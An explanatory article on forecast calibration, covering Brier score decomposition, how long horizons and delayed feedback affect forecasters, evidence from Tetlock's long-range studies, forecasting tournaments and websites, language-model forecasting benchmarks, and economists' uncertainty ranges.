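# Feedback delay, long time horizons and the calibration of confidence

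## Calibration and the three kinds of delay

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely, about 80% happen. A forecaster is overconfident if their probabilities are too extreme for the outcomes, and underconfident if they are too close to 50%. Psychologists and meteorologists have measured calibration in people for decades, and researchers now measure it in AI systems that state how sure they are of their own work. The time it takes to find out whether a judgment was right ranges from seconds for a quiz answer to as long as a generation for a forecast about world politics.

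In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, backed by a verifiable test explosion. In 1997 he put a similar list to 34 forecasters. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, so a 25-year forecast about North Korea from 1988 could not be scored for 18 years. Forecasts about countries that did not test took longer, and those for Iran and Brazil on the 1997 list could not be settled until 2022. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea, which tested nine years later, was "5 to 10 years away". Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* after the last window had closed.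 Over 25 years, specialists in nuclear proliferation had given an average of 72% to the countries that went on to test and 9% to those that did not. The other forecasters had given 52% and 13%.

Being right about North Korea does not make a forecaster well calibrated. The test explosion was consistent with forecasts of 60%, 70% and 95%, so it could not show which was the right number. Checking whether 70% was right requires a large number of 70% judgments and a count of how many came true. That evidence accumulates very slowly when each judgment takes decades to settle.

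### Two skills in one score

Probabilities can be well calibrated and still useless. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow an example from Liberman and Tversky: a doctor who always puts the chance that a newborn is male at 50% is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about any particular child. This doctor lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. (Many papers call it "resolution", a word forecasters also use for settling a question.) A doctor who always says 100% or 0% and is often wrong is overconfident, but still discriminates if boys are more common among the newborns given 100% than among those given 0%.

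Stone and Opel also found that the two skills respond to different training. Their participants made judgments about art history, and feedback on the accuracy of those judgments reduced their overconfidence but did not change their discrimination. Teaching them about art history improved their discrimination but made them more overconfident.

The usual measure of a probability forecast, the Brier score, mixes both skills. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not; someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that judges get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The algebra is short. A judge who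 believes *p* and says *f* expects a score of

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

and the only part that depends on what the judge says, (*f* − *p*)², vanishes when *f* = *p*. The logarithmic score is proper too, and much harsher on failed certainty: a forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens incurs an unlimited penalty.

Murphy separated the two skills in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. For each group *k*, let *w*ₖ be its share of all forecasts, *f*ₖ the stated probability and *o*ₖ the fraction of its events that happened. Let *o* be the base rate, meaning how often the events happen across all the questions. Then, summing over the groups,

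Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + *o*(1 − *o*) − Σ *w*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)²

which is calibration error, plus uncertainty, minus discrimination. The uncertainty term is the score of someone who states the base rate every time, as Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain, so it describes the questions and not the judge. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers an intuitive reading of the other two terms. Replace every stated probability with the frequency that turned out to lie behind it. The improvement in the score is the calibration error, and the margin by which these corrected forecasts beat the base rate is the discrimination.

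Suppose the base rate is 30%. Forecaster A says 90% on a quarter of the questions and 10% on the rest, and is calibrated. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and discrimination is ¼(0.9 − 0.3)² + ¾(0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.12. With no calibration error, A scores 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09. Forecaster B knows nothing about any single question and says 30% each time, so B is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21. Forecaster C keeps using A's numbers after they have lost any relation to outcomes, so events happen 30% of the time whether C says 90% or 10%. C has no discrimination and a calibration error of 0.12, for a score of 0.21 + 0.12 = 0.33. C knows as little as B and scores worse only because C still gives confident forecasts.

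The scores of real forecasts split up the same way. Across all periods in the nuclear study, the proliferation specialists had a Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057. Calibration error accounted for almost none of that difference (0.002 against 0.003), while the specialists had twice the discrimination (0.046 against 0.023). The small calibration errors make both groups look slightly better than they are. About two thirds of all answers in the study were zero, which is easy to get right for a country that never tests. Squaring also shrinks the errors, so being ten percentage points off in every group of forecasts adds only 0.01 to the Brier score.

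### What distance has to cost

Information becomes less useful for predicting an outcome the further off the outcome is, because chance events accumulate in between. The speed of this loss varies a great deal. In weather simulations, tiny errors in the starting data make the forecast useless within weeks, whereas national borders and nuclear arsenals change so slowly that Tetlock and colleagues chose them to give long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Where the information does lose its value, discrimination must also fall, until every forecaster is in B's position. Calibration need not fall, since B is perfectly calibrated.

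A more ordinary case falls between A and B. As A's questions move further into the future, the events A would rate at 90% might happen only 60% of the time, and those A would rate at 10% might happen 20% of the time. If A notices and says 60% and 20% instead, A stays perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.18. If A keeps saying 90% and 10%, the score is 0.21, the same as for B, who knows only the base rate. So a worse Brier score at long range does not necessarily mean worse calibration, and an overconfident expert can get the same score as a calibrated forecaster who knows much less. Forecasters can also become underconfident about distant events if they move their estimates too far towards the base rate.

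However, B has to know the base rate to be calibrated. Tetlock and colleagues compared their forecasters with a rule that always stated the true frequency of change for each period, and they note that no observer in 1988 or 1997 could have known those frequencies. If B says 30% and the world shifts so that 40% of the events happen, B is miscalibrated too. Distance can therefore harm the calibration even of a judge who claims no special knowledge, because the base rate can become outdated.

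The uncertainty term can also change. When a question asks whether an event will happen within a set number of years, a longer window gives the event more time to happen. In the nuclear data, the base rate was 2% over 5 years and 12% over 25. That difference alone raises the Brier score of a judge who states the base rate from about 0.02 to about 0.10. Differences in raw Brier scores across horizons therefore partly reflect differences in the questions.

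Merkle and Hartman note that the split requires rounding forecasts into groups, that it gives biased estimates of the true components, and that a base rate means little across a mixture of elections, epidemics and share prices. Their example is a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, in which competitors updated their forecasts daily until each question closed. The organisers averaged the daily scores within each question and then across questions. This average combines forecasts made months ahead with forecasts made the day before, so it hides any effect of how far ahead they were made.

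### Three other measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a common measure in work on AI systems. It groups judgments into bands by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and success rate across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more judgments. Forecaster B has an ECE of zero despite knowing nothing.

AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received more confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adjusting the stated probabilities without changing their order leaves AUROC the same.

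The recalibration slope is a number fitted to forecasts or market prices. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, applies it to prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, by fitting

logit(chance that the event happens) = *a* + *b* · logit(price), with logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)).

When *a* is near zero, a slope *b* above 1 means that prices are too close to 50% (underconfidence), and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme (overconfidence). With a slope of 1.83, for instance, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a chance of about 83%.

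The table applies all of these to the worked example, in which uncertainty is 0.21 throughout.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, near questions, says 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.86 | 1 |
| A, distant questions, says 60% or 20% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.68 | 1 |
| A, distant questions, still says 90% or 10% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
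| B, always says 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 | none (no spread) |
| C, says 90% or 10% without information | 0.12 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |

### Horizon, feedback delay and task length

"Delay" can mean three things here. The first, forecast horizon, is the time between a judgment and the event that settles it. The 1997 forecasters rated Pakistan over 5 years and over 25 years in a single sitting, with the same knowledge, so only the horizon differed.

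Feedback delay is the time between making a judgment and learning the result. It can be long even when the horizon is zero. When a physician examines a patient and puts the chance of pneumonia at 60%, the patient already either has pneumonia or doesn't. The X-ray may come back the next day, or the patient may go home and the physician may never find out whether it was pneumonia.

Task length is the number of steps an agent takes before anyone knows the single outcome, and it has little to do with calendar time. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which are programs built on language models that search the web and read pages. The agents could take up to 80 actions on each research question and stated their confidence at every step. One run produced seven statements of confidence but only one outcome to check them against. The agent had to identify a headmaster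 who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence was 70% at the first search, 55% at the fourth, 85% when it opened a page on Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and 95% at the seventh and last step.

In tasks of this kind, an agent can take a sound step in an attempt that later fails, so it matters whether its confidence is about the step or the whole attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that existing training methods had compared an agent's confidence with whether the current step was correct, and instead compares it with whether the whole attempt eventually succeeds. An agent could be well calibrated by one standard and badly by the other.

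Each kind of delay causes a different problem. A long horizon reduces the information available to a judge, and therefore the judge's discrimination. A feedback delay leaves that information intact but postpones correction, so a judge who habitually says 90% when 70% would be right will keep doing so for longer. A long task makes credit assignment harder, which means working out which earlier judgments or actions caused a later outcome. If the attempt fails, the judge can't tell from the result whether the second step or the fortieth caused the failure.

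These delays usually occur together. Nobody can learn a result before it exists, so the horizon sets a minimum for the feedback delay. The forecaster who waited 18 years for North Korea to test also waited 18 years for feedback. Their effects can still differ. Weather forecasters, the standard example of good calibration, can issue a five-day forecast every day and so get a result every day, each five days late, while someone who makes a single 25-year forecast gets one result in a career.

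Question difficulty is another confound. Stone and Opel describe a well-documented pattern in quiz-like tasks, in which people are overconfident on questions they get right 50 to 70% of the time and underconfident on those they get right 80 to 100% of the time. Questions about the distant future tend to be hard, so if long-range forecasters turn out to be overconfident, difficulty alone might explain it, without late feedback playing any part.

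Stone and Opel distinguish three kinds of feedback: whether one judgment was right, a summary of how accurate a person's judgments have been, and information about the subject itself. A long wait for outcomes delays only the first two. An expert on nuclear proliferation can keep reading about centrifuges for 25 years before learning whether a forecast was right. If the art-history result carries over, that reading would improve the expert's discrimination but also make the expert more overconfident.

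### Kind and wicked environments

The expectation that late feedback causes miscalibration draws heavily on the work of psychologist Robin Hogarth, who in 2001 contrasted kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied directly to the judgment, with wicked ones, where it is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells his example of an early twentieth-century New York physician who felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid. The predictions always came true because the physician's hands were spreading the disease. Learning Spy's *is teaching a wicked game* quotes a more everyday contrast from Hogarth, between a meteorologist, who gets accurate and timely feedback, and an emergency-room physician.

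Later writers made fast feedback a condition of expertise. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite Hogarth among others in saying that experts need "immediate, accurate feedback". Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, require a predictable environment and an opportunity to learn its regularities. A long horizon makes outcomes harder to predict, and late feedback makes the regularities harder to learn.

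In the 2015 version, an environment is wicked when the cases a person learned from do not match the cases the person now has to judge, whether or not the feedback is late. A manager who sees the job performance only of applicants with high test scores learns in a wicked environment, however quickly the performance reviews arrive. An environment where complete and accurate records arrive ten years late can still be kind if conditions have not changed in the meantime. On this account, delay does harm indirectly, when conditions change before the feedback arrives or when the slowest results never reach the judge.

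## Forecasters' records from weeks to 25 years

The IARPA tournament let researchers follow the confidence of thousands of forecasters for three years. One of its five competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and paid those who stayed for a year $150 to $250. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 of these volunteers on 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. IARPA chose the questions and left out any whose answer it considered more than 90% certain.

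The forecasters gave every possible answer a probability and could keep revising it until the question closed. Moore and colleagues treated the probability of a forecaster's favourite answer as that person's confidence, then counted how often the favourite proved right. Average confidence was 65.4% and accuracy was 63.3%, so the forecasters were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. Reviews of earlier research, little of it on forecasting, had put the usual gap at about 9 points.

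Forecasters were less accurate when a question's closing date was further off, but they were also less confident, much like forecaster A after noticing that distant questions are harder. Their confidence stayed slightly higher than their accuracy as the date approached. The early gap was smaller than one might expect, since people tend to be most overconfident on hard questions. Some of the gain in accuracy needed no foresight, because a question about whether something will happen by a deadline gets easier every day that it doesn't happen and less time remains.

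Near-certain forecasts were the exception. Forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time, but forecasts of 100%, which made up 7.8% of the total, came true only 84% of the time. Forecasts above 95% did worst when people made them early in a question's life. If every forecast counts equally, the 16-point shortfall on forecasts of 100% adds about 1.2 points to the average gap.

Moore and colleagues measured time as a share of each question's life, so forecasts that count as equally early can have very different horizons. Questions stayed open for 1 to 549 days, with an average of 114. A forecast made a tenth of the way through a 10-day question was made nine days before the question closed, while one made at the same point in a 500-day question was made 450 days before. According to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), most of the project's forecasts had horizons of one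 to six months.

Muehlhauser also cites an unpublished report by the project on how accuracy varied with the number of days left before a question closed. About 375 days ahead, ordinary forecasters had an AUROC close to 0.5, which means they had almost no discrimination. Superforecasters, the small group with the best records, did much better, and discriminated about as well 375 days ahead as 125 days ahead. Moore and colleagues left superforecasters out of their analysis, so a year ahead, most of the people they studied were close to forecaster B's position and could have stayed calibrated only by giving probabilities near the base rate.

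### What an hour of training changed

The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of online training before their first forecast. The training taught participants to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models where they could. It warned them about overconfidence and excess caution. It also included a test in which they stated their confidence in each answer and then saw how accurate they had been.

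| Condition | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Among people who worked alone, training cut overconfidence by about half, mainly by lowering their confidence. The effect lasted the whole forecasting year, about nine months. Feedback may have helped preserve it, since the project updated everyone's Brier scores each time a question closed. But because everyone got this feedback, the experiment can't show how much it contributed.

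Moore and colleagues found that forecasters in their second or third year were no better calibrated than newcomers, which suggests that the feedback itself wasn't teaching calibration. Calibration was good from the start and stayed about the same. They speculate that learning from experience and the fading of the training might have cancelled each other out. Judging by this record, an hour of training improved calibration more than up to three years of fairly prompt feedback did.

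### Long horizons on public websites

Forecasts with longer horizons are easier to find on PredictionBook, a website launched in 2008 where hobbyists wrote their own questions, stated probabilities and judged the outcomes themselves. By 2021 it had provided 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 users for analysis. Most of the forecasts came from 76 heavy users, and only 1,369 had horizons of more than five years.

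The overconfidence score in the table below is the fraction of the way to 50% that all the forecasts would have to move to get the best possible Brier score. A score of 10%, for example, means a forecast of 90% should have been 86%.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 10.4% |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 10.4% |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 9.3% |
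| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 8.2% |

By these numbers, forecasters became more accurate and slightly less overconfident as they looked further ahead. But events happened less often than they forecast, and this gap grew with the time horizon. Based on straight lines fitted to regular users' forecasts, a forecast of 80% corresponded to a real chance of about 74% when the outcome was less than a year away and about 58% when it was more than five years away. A forecast of 30% corresponded to about 27% at the short horizon and 15% at the long one. These lines are rough, and beyond a year they did not produce well-calibrated forecasts when applied to the half of the data not used to fit them. They are therefore better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

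The overconfidence score could fall while this bias grew because the score treats high and low forecasts differently. Suppose events forecast at 80% happen only 60% of the time, and events forecast at 20% happen only 10% of the time. Both forecasts are too high, but moving them towards 50% would reduce the first error and increase the second. With equal numbers of each, the best correction is to move the forecasts 17% of the way towards 50%, which counts as overconfidence. With four 20% forecasts for every 80% forecast, the best correction is to move them 13% further from 50%, which counts as underconfidence. High forecasts were rarer at long range on PredictionBook, which pushed the score down.

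Most questions on the site asked whether a particular event would happen. People may hesitate to give a low probability to an event that sounds plausible and has years to happen, even if such events are rare. This could explain why distant events happened less often than forecast.

Metaculus, a more formal site that started in 2015, had a different overconfidence score. It published medians of many people's estimates, with more weight on recent ones. On 798 yes-or-no questions, these medians would have needed to move about 30% further from 50% to get the best Brier score, both within a year and at longer horizons. They were well calibrated within a year, but at longer horizons events again happened less often than forecast. Because most of the forecasts were low, this error also counted as underconfidence.

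### How the choice of questions can reverse a trend

PredictionBook's Brier scores improve as the time horizon lengthens. This could be a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, so it need not mean that people predict the distant future more accurately.

Pooling forecasts on easy and hard questions can make distant forecasts look better than near ones. Suppose forecasts of whether a share price will rise over the next month score 0.22 a month ahead and 0.18 on the last day, where lower scores are better. Forecasts of whether Sweden will test a nuclear weapon within five years score 0.06 at the start and 0.02 a month before the deadline. Both sets improve as the date approaches, but the pooled average is 0.12 a month ahead and 0.06 five years ahead. The five-year forecasts look twice as good because they are all about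 Sweden, which is the easier question.

niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, tested for this by comparing forecasts from the two websites in three ways. Across all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, which is next to nothing. Across questions, those that took longer to settle had slightly *better* scores on PredictionBook, and on Metaculus there was no clear relationship. Only the comparison within questions gave the same clear answer on both sites: people forecast an event more accurately when it was closer.

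The comparison within questions is the best of the three because it holds the event constant, so differences in subject or difficulty can't explain the result. But it doesn't reliably show how fast accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. The average slopes that niplav fitted would take the Brier score past its worst possible value after about a year. Estimates of how far ahead Metaculus forecasts become no better than chance ranged from 75 days to 3.6 years, depending on the shape of the curve.

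Calibration can't be measured from one question, so testing how it changes with time horizon requires pooling many questions and comparing early and late forecasts on the same set. Moore and colleagues did this, so their result is more informative about the effect of time horizon than the PredictionBook table, even though their questions covered much shorter periods.

### Political experts over one to five years

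Tetlock's earlier project on expert political judgment, published in 2005, found much more overconfidence than the tournament did. Moore and colleagues cite an average of 12 points. Overconfidence exceeded 20 points among experts forecasting long-term outcomes in their own field and was about 3 points among people forecasting short-term outcomes outside their field. Tetlock told Muehlhauser that "long-term" usually meant three to five years and "short-term" one or two.

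The two groups differ in expertise as well as time horizon, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that overconfidence grows with the horizon. The experts may have been overconfident because of their expertise. The contrast with the tournament is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Tetlock's experts lacked timely feedback, but they also had no training in probability, little practice and no reward for accuracy, and any of these could account for part of the difference.

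### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The 25-year nuclear forecasts came from the same project. In 1997 its 34 forecasters also received 40 questions about whether a region would secede from a country or a border would move through force or negotiation. Nine of the 34 were specialists on such disputes. Fifteen of the 47 people who forecast nuclear proliferation in 1988 and 1997 were specialists on that subject.

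The table compares the forecasters with a rule that always forecasts the true base rate. Average bias is the average forecast across all forecasters minus the base rate. The last column is calculated from the averages and spreads that Tetlock and colleagues published for each horizon, as explained below.

| Topic and horizon | Base rate | Brier, specialists | Brier, others | Brier, base-rate rule | Average bias (points) | Slope, specialists / others |
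|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | +2 | 0.8 / 0.6 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0 | 1.1 / 1.0 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | +6 | 0.8 / 0.7 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | −3 | 1.3 / 1.1 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −1 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | −3 | 0.7 / 0.7 |

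Error grew by about 0.002 Brier points a year on the nuclear questions and 0.005 on the border questions. Much of this growth reflects the rising base rates. On borders, the base-rate rule's score got worse by 0.08 between 5 and 25 years, and the forecasters' by 0.09. Their lead over the rule stayed small, at 0.03 at 5 years, 0.04 at 10 and 0.02 at 25. The nuclear specialists kept more of their lead and still beat the rule by 0.05 at 25 years.

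Expertise helped on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a bomb is better understood than the politics of secession. They also found that accuracy fell more slowly on proliferation, where expertise had helped from the beginning.

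The calibration error on borders was as tiny as on nuclear weapons, at about 0.002. But these figures combine all three horizons, so errors in opposite directions at 5 and 25 years could cancel out. The published averages allow a rough check of each horizon. A straight line fitted from forecasts to outcomes has

slope = *o*(1 − *o*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (variance of the forecasts)

where *o* is the share of forecasts about events that happened, *m*₁ is the average forecast for those events and *m*₀ is the average for events that did not happen. As with the recalibration slope, a value below 1 indicates overconfidence. For non-specialists on borders at 25 years, the slope is 0.225 × 0.775 × (0.41 − 0.14) / 0.068, or about 0.7.

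The calibration slope for border forecasts falls steadily as the horizon lengthens, showing mild underconfidence at 5 years and overconfidence at 25. The nuclear forecasts show no such trend. They were about right at 10 years and too extreme at 5 and 25, but the 5-year slope depends on a single country because only Pakistan's 1998 tests counted as a change. The overconfidence on borders barely raised the Brier score, since a slope of 0.7 adds only about 0.006 to a total of 0.15.

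Part of this overconfidence may come from noise. If people turn the same hunch into 20% one day and 40% the next, their forecasts spread out more than their knowledge justifies, and the slope falls. Averaging forecasts removes much of that noise. Tetlock and colleagues found that combining forecasters' answers improved accuracy most at 25 years, where they suspect disagreement was mostly noise. At 5 and 10 years, a more complex method designed to pool forecasters' private knowledge did slightly better than a simple average.

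At 25 years, forecasters expected too many new nuclear powers and too few border changes. The average bias shows no general tendency to overestimate how much will happen in the distant future. PredictionBook's users mostly did overestimate it, perhaps because of the questions they chose to write.

All of these results depend on very few events. The nuclear results come from three countries. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, but three of those involved Ethiopia, two Russia and two Serbia, so they were not nine independent tests. Whether the line between China and India changed is disputed, and counting it as changed would have raised the 25-year Brier score on borders from 0.15 to 0.17, erasing the forecasters' lead over the base-rate rule's score in the table. Forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points.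 Tetlock and colleagues say they never made these questions a priority, because few people expected to find any skill at 25 years.

### Why older forecasts teach little

Muehlhauser, writing for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, looked for past collections of forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, which might have made it unnecessary to wait for new ones. He also commissioned a new study of such collections, but concluded that they were of little use.

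Many forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at 232 million in 2000. The later study found two sources for the true number, but their figures differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

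The biggest problem for calibration is that forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Some used words such as "possibly" or "likely", which different people take to mean very different probabilities.

A high success rate may also just reflect easy questions, and most of the old studies include no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a survey of educated people at the time. Their forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever checked the forecasts. When one method did better than another, the reason was unclear because the studies had not assigned methods at random.

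Muehlhauser doubted that the findings of even good studies would apply to Open Philanthropy's own forecasts. Its staff wrote their questions quickly while preparing grants, often about events without a clear base rate, whereas Tetlock's team had worded its questions carefully. The obvious remedy is to run new experiments with clear questions and stated probabilities, but each one takes at least ten years to produce a result.

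### The first results from a 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. Some questions were due to resolve within a few years and others as late as 2100, so the experiment is still under way. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, all of them short-term.

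The forecasters badly underestimated progress in AI. Three questions were about AI scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the results that occurred a 9.7% probability, and experts gave them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%.

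Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

These errors were large for a horizon of only two or three years, but they are weaker evidence about calibration than they look, because all four AI results had the same cause. Language models improved faster than expected, and someone who misjudged that trend would get all four wrong. Long-range forecasts are especially prone to this problem, since a single development can affect hundreds of apparently separate questions.

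Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

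The tournament also tested whether a good short-term record identifies the people to trust about the long term. So far it has offered little help, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. Giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters would therefore not favour either the optimists or the pessimists. The next large group of answers is due in 2030, when researchers can check whether the people who did well over three years also did well over eight.

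### Language models as forecasters

Language models can answer thousands of questions in a day, so researchers can compare them with people without recruiting new forecasters for every test. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses market questions, which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and dataset questions. Dataset questions are about whether a number, such as a share price or an economic indicator, will have risen by each of up to eight future dates.

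In 2024, leading models did about as well as the median member of the public and clearly worse than superforecasters. The gap then closed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 Brier points and extrapolated that models would catch up in June 2026 on dataset questions and in August on market questions. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that models matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May and that a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions by July, both slightly earlier than extrapolated.

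The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those the newest models answered. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions. In its summer 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. They still took the top four places in the summer 2026 individual ranking.

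Neither result establishes that models match people at long range. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have been settled, and that these lean towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the longer questions, which need more judgment, have not yet been settled. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, but the benchmark's timetable supports its point. A new system enters the main ranking after 50 days and the preliminary one after about 10, when only its forecasts for 10 days ahead or less can be reflected.

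*LEAP* (2026) splits language models' forecasts by horizon, at 7, 30 and 60 days. It compares a standard forecasting method with a new one that spreads probability more cautiously over the possible answers. Forecasting became harder as the horizon lengthened, and the cautious method's advantage grew on all four measures of accuracy. This could be because models asked in the standard way do not lower their confidence enough for distant events, or because the new method makes better use of the evidence. The scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations. The longest horizon, 60 days, is about half the average time that questions in the Good Judgment Project stayed open.

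## Economists' and weather forecasters' stated uncertainty

Forecasters of growth, inflation and rain answer the same question many times at fixed lead times. Economists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters can forecast a year's growth eight times, from the first quarter of the year before to the last quarter of the year itself. The survey collects forecasts at all eight lead times for every year, so the long-range and short-range forecasts concern the same outcomes. In a tournament, by contrast, forecasters choose which questions to answer, and the questions that stay open for years may be easier than those that close within weeks. A longer horizon also raised the base rate for nuclear tests and border changes, but it doesn't for growth, because a year's growth is a single number no matter how early economists forecast it.

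The drawback is that outcomes accumulate slowly. A survey that runs for 28 years covers only 28 annual growth rates, no matter how many economists take part.

### Checking a range against later errors

Economists usually state their uncertainty as a range, or as probabilities spread over possible values. The simplest check is to count how often the ranges contain the outcome, which for 80% ranges should be 80% of the time. A lower share means the ranges are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident, while a higher share means underconfidence.

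Another check compares the width of the ranges with the size of the later errors. Researchers convert each range into a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical error the forecaster expects, and compare it with the typical size of the actual errors. They can also divide each squared error by the square of the stated standard deviation and average the results. The average should be 1, but it is 4 if errors are typically twice as large as forecasters expected.

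A range can miss because it is too narrow or because its centre is wrong. An economist who keeps forecasting 3% inflation while inflation drifts down to 2% will miss often, even with ranges of a sensible width.

Neither check measures discrimination, which is whether a central bank gives wider ranges when its errors will be larger. A bank that always published the range its past errors justified would be calibrated but, like forecaster B, unable to tell an unusually uncertain year from an ordinary one.

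### US economists over two years

Clements (2012), in *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, applied both checks to US forecasts of growth and inflation for 1983 to 2010. In the table, stated uncertainty is the average standard deviation across economists, and actual error is the standard deviation of the errors in their average forecast, both in percentage points. The hit rates are for individual economists' 90% ranges, centred on their best single forecast. Each hit rate is based on more than 600 ranges.

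| Quarters ahead | Growth, stated | Growth, actual | Growth, hits | Inflation, stated | Inflation, actual | Inflation, hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.60 | 61% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 71% |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.39 | 65% | 0.84 | 0.58 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 64% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 77% | 0.73 | 0.36 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 90% | 0.70 | 0.27 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 91% | 0.61 | 0.22 | 97% |
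| 1 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 95% | 0.48 | 0.19 | 96% |

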